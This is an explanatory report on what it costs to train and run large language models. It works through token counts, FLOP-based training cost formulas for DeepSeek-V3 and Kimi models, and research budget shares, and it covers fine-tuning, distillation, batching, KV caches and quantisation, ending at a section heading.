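# The cost of training and running large language models, and who can afford to produce text at scale

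## What goes into producing text with a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a request for a 750-word article on rising rents, it produces the article a small piece at a time, and each piece takes a roughly constant amount of computation. Running the model this way is called inference. A developer first has to create the model through training, a far larger computation over a huge collection of existing text.

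Training is a fixed cost. Someone must pay all of it before the model writes its first article, and the amount is the same whether the model goes on to write one article or a billion. Inference is mostly a marginal cost, meaning the cost that each further article adds. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes training as a large capital outlay that a developer makes once per model generation, and inference as the running expense from then on. Training costs around ten billion times as much as generating a single article, so few organisations can afford to create a leading model, but almost anyone can afford to have one write an article.

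### From prompt to article

Software first cuts the request into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and rare words take more tokens. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token, the surname "Mangione" two and "flugelhorn" four. The ratio of words to tokens also varies by language. For ordinary English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, so a 750-word article is about 1,000 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens for its own models, so the same article could be about 940 to 1,250 tokens.

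The model processes the request and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that in one current model has about 160,000 entries. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. As Press (2025) explains in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, the software keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so only the newest one needs fresh work. An article of about a thousand tokens still takes about a thousand passes through the model, one after another, and an article twice as long takes twice as many. *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) calls generating one token at a time the predominant method. Diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once, are an alternative.

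The finished article may be only a small part of what the model writes. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, and OpenAI bills these "reasoning tokens" as output even though they don't appear in the answer. In the tests for *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 234,000 tokens per run with reasoning on and 23,000 with it off. Those were difficult technical tasks, and a routine article probably needs less reasoning, but 1,000 tokens is best treated as a minimum.

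### The work in one pass

Each pass is a long series of multiplications and additions involving the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a network that processes text in layers. In practice, a model is a very large file of these numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it.

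In the simplest design, the model uses every parameter to process every token. Most of the largest recent models whose makers publish the details use a mixture-of-experts design instead. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that the developer replaces one large block of the network with many smaller sub-networks, called "experts", and a gating function sends each token to a few of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, under 4 percent of the total.

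A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 at roughly half a byte per parameter, so the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Although the computation needed for an article depends largely on the number of active parameters, anyone running the model needs enough hardware to hold all its parameters before generating any text.

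Computation is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A pass takes about two FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) builds on this rule. Kimi K3 thus needs about 208 billion FLOP per token and 208 trillion for the article. The rule leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. According to Press's formulas, this work adds only about 2 percent by the thousandth token in a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese mixture-of-experts model. It would add a significant amount for a text the length of a book.

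This work runs on GPUs, graphics processors that carry out many simple operations in parallel. NVIDIA (2026), the main manufacturer, tested Kimi K3 on eight of its GB300 chips. An older NVIDIA chip, the H100, has a top speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the arithmetic for the article would take one chip about a fifth of a second at that speed. Real systems run well below top speed because chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Operators recover part of the loss by processing many requests in a batch.

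### What training adds

Training begins with the same kind of pass. The model predicts each next token in existing text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual next token. An algorithm then works backwards through the network, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts two FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, for a total of six.

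From these two rules anyone can work out how training compares with writing. Let *N* be the number of active parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training text and *T* the number of tokens in the article:

training ÷ one article = 6*ND* ÷ 2*NT* = 3*D* ÷ *T*

Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 gives no figure for the amount of training text, but Press reports 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as writing does, whatever the model's size, so training DeepSeek-V3 took about as much computation as writing 44 billion articles of 1,000 tokens each with it. If the model wrote ten tokens for each one the reader sees, the figure would still be over four billion.

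The gap is somewhat narrower in dollars, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. DeepSeek-V3's training run reportedly cost \$5.6 million, according to Press. If an H100 rents for \$2 an hour, as Erdil assumed in 2025, and does useful work only a tenth of the time, the computation for one article costs about 0.04 cents. The training run cost about 13 billion times as much.

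That \$5.6 million covers only the final training run, the one that produced the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, trial models and generated training data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took less than a quarter of research computing budgets at all three companies they examined. Creating a model therefore costs more than the final run alone, which makes the gap between that cost and the cost of producing an article even wider.

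Inference is still a significant expense for the companies that provide it. A fraction of a cent per article is too little to deter someone who wants one, but it adds up across all of a company's users. Erdil observes that total spending on inference has come to rival or exceed the original cost of training because so many people send so many requests.

### Four ways to obtain a generator

A producer of text does not have to pay for all of this alone. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Development of FMs*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 report by the British competition regulator, lists several ways for businesses to get the use of a model: building one from scratch, working with a developer to enhance an existing one, buying access through an API, or using a ready-made plug-in. An API is a paid connection to a model that stays on the provider's machines. A plug-in or a chatbot subscription works in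 much the same way but is billed differently. Businesses can now also download a model and run it themselves.

| Route | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Whom the producer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Data, staff, experiments, the final training run | Computation for each token | Investors or a state, chip makers, data centres |
| Adapt an existing model | Example texts and a short training run | Computation, or a provider's fee, for each token | The original developer and its licence or terms |
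| Run downloaded weights | Hardware, if bought, and the skill to set it up | Electricity, or rent for GPUs by the hour | Chip sellers or a cloud company; the developer for any newer model |
| Buy tokens through an API | Next to nothing | The provider's price per token | The provider, for every text |

**Training** a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UK government's competition authority also named vast quantities of data and highly skilled researchers among the requirements. Less ambitious projects exist, often with state backing. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, built for the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" programme. The plan was to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, a modest installation by current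 standards. As of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A developer that trains its own model controls what the model will and will not write, and no other developer can withdraw it.

**Adapting** a model, or fine-tuning it, means training it a little further on chosen examples, such as a few thousand articles in one newspaper's style. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token still applies, but to far less text. Training on ten million tokens would take roughly a millionth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, for a model of the same size. Low-rank adaptation, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, lowers the cost further by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Collecting good examples may be harder than the training. The producer must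 still run the adapted model by one of the other two routes, on its own or rented machines or on the provider's.

**Running downloaded weights** is possible because some developers publish their models' parameters. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, puts the size of these open-weight models at under one billion to nearly three trillion parameters, and warns that some licences restrict commercial use. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported on the release of Kimi K3, which is at the top of that range, and said developers can download it, modify it and run it on their own machines. Moonshot AI has already paid for the training, so everyone else's costs start with hardware. Producers who use open models give up a little quality, since the four highest-ranked models in September 2026 were closed and the next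 four open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). They also cannot rebuild the model, because none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. But nobody can recall the weights after release, and people can run them without a provider monitoring their use.

For a producer running its own model, costs depend on whether it buys or rents the machines. Bought hardware is a fixed cost, and each article then adds little beyond electricity. Rented hardware costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so, as *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) notes, anything that makes the model run faster makes each text cheaper. Running the model faster does not lower the price for an API customer.

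**Buying tokens through an API** needs no hardware and little preparation. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) calculates the cost of a request by multiplying the numbers of input and output tokens by their respective prices and adding the results. An API is plainly the cheapest way to produce ten articles, but it may not be the cheapest way to produce a great many. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) looks for the point at which total API spending equals the cost of buying and running one's own machines. If the hardware costs *F*, and each article costs *p* through the API and *m* on one's own machines, the totals are equal after *F* ÷ (*p* − *m*) articles, provided the machines can produce that many in their working life. A small producer may never reach that number. A provider can keep its chips busy by serving many customers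 at once, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which analyses inference as a production process, finds that marginal cost falls as output grows, though with diminishing returns.

Customers who use a model through an API depend on the provider, which sets the rates and limits, can change the model without notice, can see what they generate, and can close their accounts. This matters less with open-weight models, because many companies sell API access to models they did not train. A customer turned away by one of these hosts can buy the same model from another or download it, while a closed model is available only from its developer and the developer's chosen resellers. Gillin reports that in August 2026 open-weight models made up 56 percent of the token traffic through one large gateway, run by the software company Vercel, up from 7 percent the previous December.

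## What does it cost to train a model?

The cost of a training run depends on how much arithmetic it needs, how fast the chips do it, and the price of an hour on a chip. Developers seldom publish their full costs, so most available figures are estimates, usually made with a short formula.

### The formula, worked for DeepSeek-V3

For a model with *N* active parameters and *D* training tokens, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives:

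training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Turning this into money requires the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and its utilisation, the share of that peak that goes into useful work. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published the inputs and its own cost estimate. The company used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a utilisation of 38.9 percent on a cluster of 2,048 of these chips. DeepSeek assumed a price of \$2 an hour per chip in 2024.

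| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in the run | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Useful work per chip-hour | 989 trillion × 0.389 × 3,600 | 1.39 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Chip time | 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.39 × 10¹⁸ | 2.37 million GPU-hours |
| Cost | 2.37 million × \$2 | \$4.7 million |

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the total cost of training the model at \$5.576 million, for 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pre-training, the main pass through 14.8 trillion tokens, cost \$5.328 million. Extending the length of text the model can handle cost \$238,000. Post-training, which turns a raw text-predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, cost \$10,000.

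The formula covers only pre-training, and its estimate is 11 percent too low because it leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another. Zhao and colleagues include that computation and count about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the six-FLOP rule. Their count raises the estimate to 2.67 million GPU-hours and \$5.3 million, almost exactly the published figure.

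This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same company measured the utilisation on the same kind of cluster. It mainly shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people have doubted them. Press's scaling formula is a more independent check because it does not use DeepSeek's speed measurements. It predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported total, but a cost of only \$2.9 million, because Press assumed cheaper computation.

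An outsider usually has to guess the utilisation as well as the price. Denain and Wu, whose study for the research group Epoch AI uses the same formula, assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pre-training on H800s and a price of \$1.50 to \$3.00 per GPU-hour. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size at the peak speed used above, those ranges give a cost of about \$4 million to \$18 million. Such an estimate is good enough to distinguish a \$5 million run from a \$50 million one, but not to make much finer distinctions.

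The formula also accounts for most of the difference in cost between DeepSeek-V3 and its more expensive contemporaries. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, for similar or worse performance. At \$2 an hour, that is about \$62 million. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, a little over 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Zhao and colleagues put its training at 2,448 billion FLOP per token, nearly ten times DeepSeek-V3's figure.

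### What the published figures leave out

DeepSeek calculated the \$5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 by pricing the chip hours on its own cluster as if it had rented them. This may overstate the run's share of the hardware and electricity costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that cost estimates for leading models were about twice as high when based on cloud rental prices as when based on electricity plus a share of the hardware's purchase price. But a developer that owns its chips has to pay for the whole cluster before it can start training. At an illustrative \$20,000 a chip, 2,048 chips would cost about \$41 million.

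The larger omission is the work done before the run. The technical report states that the total leaves out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which developers remove or change one feature of a model at a time to see what difference it makes. The total also covers only DeepSeek-V3's own training, not that of the R1-series model DeepSeek used to teach it to reason.

These figures also leave out salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost, including their shares in the company, while chips and other hardware accounted for 47 to 67 percent and energy for 2 to 6 percent.

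A similar figure, \$4.6 million, circulated in November 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quotes chief executive Yang Zhilin as saying that this "is not an official number". Yang added that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

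The underlying model has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot, like DeepSeek, used H800s. At DeepSeek's utilisation and price, the formula gives a pre-training cost of \$4.3 million. So \$4.6 million is believable as the cost of the final run's computation, but it is a poor guide to what Moonshot spent on the work leading up to that run.

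Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but Moonshot AI's model card doesn't include a token count, so the formula gives only a cost per token. On the same assumptions, each trillion tokens of training text would cost about \$0.9 million. The run would have cost about \$14 million if Moonshot used as much text as for Kimi K2, and about \$28 million if it used twice as much. These figures are illustrations that assume old chips and a 2024 price. They show that a model with 2.8 trillion total parameters need not have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to pre-train, since the formula depends on the active parameters.

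### How large a share the final run takes

Companies rarely say how they divide their computing budgets, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those disclosures with the likely cost of the models each company had released. They took the computation for each model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated it where the developer had published too little information, and converted it to dollars with the formula above. Because a company pays for a model's development some months before release, they matched each spending period with models released one quarter later. To reflect the uncertainty, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any unknown amounts of computation. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch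 AI.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | \$5 billion | 9.6% | about \$480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | \$141 million | 22.6% | about \$32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | \$216 million | 12.3% | about \$27 million |

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, which generates video. Denain and Wu estimate that training this model cost \$18 million, with a range of \$5 million to \$51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, but this is a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the research budget. Z.ai's budget covers only computing that it bought from other companies. The study's main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning,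 a form of post-training, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs. None of this seems likely to overturn the main finding, since final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, and about four or five times the estimate at the other two companies, to reach half of the budget.

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same proportions, the \$5.6 million run would correspond to between \$25 million and \$58 million of research computing. DeepSeek has not published the real figure, and a company's yearly budget does not divide neatly among its models. Still, another company starting from scratch would more realistically need tens of millions of dollars than \$5.6 million to produce such a model, excluding salaries.

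Epoch AI has also broken down total expenses at three developers. In 2025, research computing made up about 42 percent of expenses at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 45 percent at MiniMax and 59 percent at Z.ai. Staff made up 15 percent at MiniMax and 23 percent at Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from their listing documents and cover the first nine and first six months of the year, respectively. Anthropic's figure is based on press reports of its projections.

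### The most expensive models

The cost of the final training run for frontier models, the most capable of their time, has risen for a decade. Cottier and colleagues examined 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, and found that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). They wrote in June 2024 that if the trend continued, the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations.

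Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for the growth in training costs was higher, at 3.5-fold a year. The amount of computation has grown faster than the cost, at fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips account for most of the difference. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is a little over 5.

Estimates for individual runs have risen more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date, in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 that run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the highest cost had about doubled each year. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so the chart may miss the most expensive runs. On these figures, no run had cost a billion dollars by the summer of 2026. If the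 most expensive run cost \$300 million then and costs grew at Epoch AI's rate, they would reach a billion dollars about a year later.

Other estimates are much higher. In August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, quoted Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, as saying that training one frontier model costs \$3 billion to \$5 billion. He thought a developer would need \$20 billion to \$30 billion in revenue to earn this back, though a newer model would replace it within months. Cisco sells network equipment for data centres and the article gives no method, so the figure deserves less weight than Epoch AI's. The two may not conflict, though. If a final run costs \$300 million to \$500 million and takes up a tenth of research computing, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole effort costs \$3 billion to \$5 billion.

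The spending of whole companies is better documented. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with \$433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, but research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025, by Epoch AI's breakdown. If the share stayed the same, research cost the company about \$6 billion that quarter, more than OpenAI spent on research in all of 2024.

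Developers that can commit to years of computing also get better prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to \$567m Q3 operating loss on \$5bn of short-term compute*, reports from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing that the company spent \$5.0 billion in the quarter on computing booked at short notice. Anthropic says in the filing that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It has signed commitments of about \$895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A newcomer that cannot make such long commitments therefore pays more per chip-hour and still needs a large number of hours. It also lacks revenue like Anthropic's, which was \$17.0 billion that quarter.

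### What an old frontier costs now

The price of matching an older model has fallen. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. It released a small version first, then larger ones in stages, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model that November. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University had already released their own copy of the full-size model, which they trained with roughly \$50,000 worth of cloud computing.

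*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;\$100* (Karpathy, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about \$43,000 to train GPT-2, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at \$8 per chip per hour. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, set out to match GPT-2 for under \$100. In January 2026, a model from this project beat GPT-2's overall score on 22 benchmarks after about three hours of training on a single machine with eight H100s, which cost \$73 to rent. By March, training took about two hours and cost \$48.

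The cost fell about 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold each year. Karpathy attributes this to newer chips, faster software, better training algorithms and better training text. Like DeepSeek's \$5.6 million, the \$73 leaves out the many trial runs that led to the final recipe. Such trials are expensive for larger models partly because small models can't replace all of them. Karpathy found that many ideas that worked on a small model carried over to a bigger one, but some settings did not, and the only way to be sure was to test at the intended size.

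A model at GPT-2's level is of little use to a publisher today, when anyone can download a far better one for free, but the rate at which its training cost fell matters more. If the cost of matching a given model kept falling 2.5-fold a year, a \$500 million run would cost about \$5 million five years later. One small model is weak evidence for that forecast, and benchmark scores are an imperfect test of whether two models are equally good. But DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama points in the same direction. This trend means that high training costs permanently keep organisations away from the newest models, but only delay their access to any given level of ability.

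### Starting from someone else's model

A developer can avoid most of these costs by adapting an existing model. DeepSeek reports that it needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens of pre-training. At that rate, continuing for another billion tokens, the equivalent of a million 750-word articles, would take 180 GPU-hours, or \$360 at \$2 an hour. A small producer would pay more because it would use the chips less efficiently and would need enough of them to hold the whole model and the extra data that training generates. Low-rank adaptation reduces the number of chips needed. Even at \$3,600, ten times the estimate, the computation would cost less than a month of a skilled engineer's time.

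Reinforcement learning costs more. The model writes many attempts at each task, software or another model scores them, and training favours the better ones. Most of the work is therefore text generation, which uses chips inefficiently. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists about \$0.53 million for this stage of MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from 2025. Commercial projects can cost far more. The software company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 (Digital Applied, 2026). Cursor has said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2, and its own training for the rest. Adapting a model to a style or subject is cheap, but adapting it to compete with the leading models at a hard task can cost more than the original training.

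In distillation, a developer trains its model to imitate the outputs of a stronger model, the "teacher", instead of paying people to write training examples. DeepSeek used distillation to give DeepSeek-V3 some of R1's reasoning ability, in a post-training stage that took 5,000 GPU-hours in total. The teacher can also be a competitor's model. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

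Denain and Wu also discuss how a company that follows the leaders could save on experiments. It can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours or the leaders' own models, and skip the experiments that failed. It should then be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent does not, and much of MiniMax's lead disappears when the video model is excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

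In the periods studied, OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research computing as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, yet both smaller companies released capable language models. Following was much cheaper than leading, however each company divided its budget. How much of the saving came from distillation is unknown, and a follower that relies on it needs continued access to the teacher model, which that model's owner can try to block.

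### Who can afford each level

| Level | Approximate cost, computing only | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Match GPT-2 | Under \$100 (2026) | A hobbyist |
| Fine-tune a large open-weight model | Hundreds to thousands of dollars at 2024 chip prices | An individual or small business with the skill |
| Add a reinforcement-learning stage | About \$0.5 million (2025) | A funded start-up or a university group |
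| Pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V3 | \$5–6 million for the final run (2024), probably tens of millions with experiments | A well-funded company or a state |
| Keep releasing models close behind the leaders | \$140–220 million a year (2024–25) | Companies with large investors, and richer states |
| Compete at the frontier | Hundreds of millions per run, billions a year with experiments (2026) | A handful of companies |

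Most organisations stop at fine-tuning and don't pre-train models, and for many of them the obstacle is a shortage of skilled people as much as of chips. A hobbyist can follow Karpathy's published recipe, but a two-month run on thousands of chips needs a team that knows how to keep it from failing, and nobody can rent that team the way they can rent the chips.

Governments can afford to train a model if they want to. The plan for South Korea's A.X K2 called for 512 chips over 70 days, or about 860,000 GPU-hours, which would cost \$4.3 million even at \$5 an hour. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on such projects, describe Switzerland's Apertus, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models and Singapore's SEA-LION, which serves Southeast Asian languages that many global models cover poorly. They warn that building a model from scratch can be prohibitively expensive and consider it far more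 cost-efficient to adapt an open one. A government that does so still controls the resulting weights.

Anyone else who wants a model that no provider can withdraw faces the same choice. A political campaign, a content business or a state propaganda office could afford to fine-tune one. Some could afford to pre-train one, although that would seldom give them better text than a model they could download for free. Even most states could not afford to train a frontier model on their present budgets. DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 chips, while Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI's data centres had the capacity of about 1.7 million H100s.

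## Why does running a model cost what it does?

A model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, needs about 140 billion FLOP of arithmetic per token, which an H100 at top speed can do in about a seventh of a millisecond. If arithmetic were the only cost, generating a million tokens on a chip rented at \$2 an hour would cost about 8 cents. Someone who rents the chips and is their only user pays nearly 300 times as much, because the chips spend almost all their time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

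### Reading the parameters

A GPU keeps the parameters in memory chips beside its processor, and the processor itself has room for only a tiny fraction of them at once. To produce a token, the GPU brings every active parameter in from memory, uses it and discards it. For the next token it does the same again. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so a pass takes as long as the slower of the two. For a model that fits on one chip and a short text, Erdil writes:

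time per pass = the larger of (bytes of parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × requests ÷ arithmetic speed)

The same reasoning applies to a model split across two chips, if we ignore the time they spend communicating. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs two. Each reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, so together they read the whole model in about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the processors do useful work about 0.3 percent of the time.

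A single user therefore gets about 48 tokens a second, faster than anyone reads. In an hour the two chips generate about 173,000 tokens and cost \$4, or about \$23 per million tokens. A 1,000-token article costs 2.3 cents.

### Sharing the reading

Once a parameter has reached the processor, the chip can apply it to many texts before discarding it. Operators therefore collect requests into a batch and produce the next token for all of them in the same pass. Each user still gets a token every 21 milliseconds, but the users now share the cost of the reading. For the two H100s, counting only the parameters and the arithmetic, the figures are:

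| Requests at once | Reading per pass | Arithmetic per pass | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | \$23 |
| 8 | 21 ms | 0.6 ms | 380 | \$2.90 |
| 64 | 21 ms | 4.5 ms | 3,000 | \$0.36 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 21 ms | 14,000 | \$0.08 |
| 600 | 21 ms | 42 ms | 14,000 | \$0.08 |

Batching stops lowering the cost per request at about 300 requests, where the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's parameters from memory. A larger batch only makes users wait longer. In Erdil's formula, this point depends on the chip and the number of bytes per parameter, but not on the size of the model.

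Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to benefit as much as dense models, which use every parameter for every token. One request to Kimi K3 uses 16 of the 896 routed experts, so the chips read only those. Other requests in the batch use different experts, which the chips must also read. If the choice of experts is random, as Erdil assumes, 64 simultaneous requests use about 68 percent of the experts. The chips then read 38 times as much expert data as for one request, so the data read per request falls by only about 40 percent. In a dense model, it would fall 64-fold. With 1,000 requests, nearly all of Kimi K3's experts are in use, and the data read per request falls about 18-fold. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore cheap to run mainly for operators with a great many simultaneous requests.

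### The record of earlier text

Engineers call the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values", two lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. All the texts in a batch share the model's parameters, but each has its own KV cache, so a larger batch takes up more memory and gives the hardware more data to read on each pass.

Llama 3 70B, which is the size of the model in the example, has 80 layers. For each token, it stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 330 kilobytes per token. The two H100s have 20 gigabytes left after loading the parameters, enough for about 61,000 tokens across all users. If each request has a 200-token prompt and the articles in progress are on average half finished, each request takes up about 700 tokens, and about 87 fit at once. The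 batch of 300 in the table would need 69 gigabytes, so two chips can't achieve the 8-cent price.

Even at 64 requests, \$0.36 is too low. The chips also have to read about 15 gigabytes of KV cache in each pass, which raises the cost to about \$0.41. Erdil assumes that real memory speed reaches at most 75 percent of the advertised figure, which raises the cost to about \$0.54. The example still leaves out prompt processing, communication between the chips and any time when fewer than 64 requests are waiting, as well as the provider's staff costs and profit.

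For long texts, reading the KV cache can cost more than reading the model's parameters. Erdil calculates this for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters that stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, each request has a cache of 36 gigabytes, and with more than seven requests in a batch, the chips spend longer reading caches than parameters. At \$2 per GPU-hour, reading the cache alone costs about \$6 per million output tokens, and a bigger batch doesn't lower that cost. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token but has to do more arithmetic. A publisher of 750-word articles seldom has this problem unless it gives the model long documents to work from.

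### Why prompts cost less than answers

The tokens of a prompt are all available from the start, so the chips can process them together and read the model's parameters only once. The model writes its answer one token at a time, so the chips have to read the parameters again for each new token. For a 512-token prompt, the two H100s need 36 milliseconds of arithmetic at full speed, but they take about 11 seconds to write 512 tokens for a single user.

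The gap between input and output costs is much narrower for a provider with full batches, because its output tokens also share the work of reading the model's weights. Erdil estimates that the chips reach about 17 percent of their practical top speed when generating text with Llama 3 70B at 16-bit precision, and probably 50 percent or more when processing prompts. On that basis, an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token, which matches the ratio of OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024.

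Producers who begin every request with the same instructions can save a little more, because the software can reuse the KV cache for the shared opening. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, tested this with 512-token prompts whose first 200 tokens were often the same. Reusing the cache cut the cost per output token by 20 to 22 percent on a busy chip and made almost no difference on a lightly used one.

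Speculative decoding uses the lower cost of processing input to generate output faster. A small model quickly drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The software accepts or rejects each drafted token by a rule that leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, so the text is no worse. Erdil calculates that if the small model's tokens are accepted 80 percent of the time, this raises the speed of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens a second at almost the same cost.

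Operators can also store the parameters in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Erdil puts Llama 3 70B at \$0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit parameters, \$0.37 with 8-bit and \$0.23 with 4-bit, and the speed rises at each step. These figures assume buyers who value speed, and they don't measure the quality of the text, which can suffer when the parameters are stored too coarsely. The saving also depends on the chip. Patil found that 8-bit parameters raised the peak output of a small dense model by 31 percent on an H100, and that of two mixture-of-experts models by 69 and 74 percent. On the older A100, which has no circuits for this 8-bit format, the dense model became 17 percent more expensive to run.

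### Speed against cost

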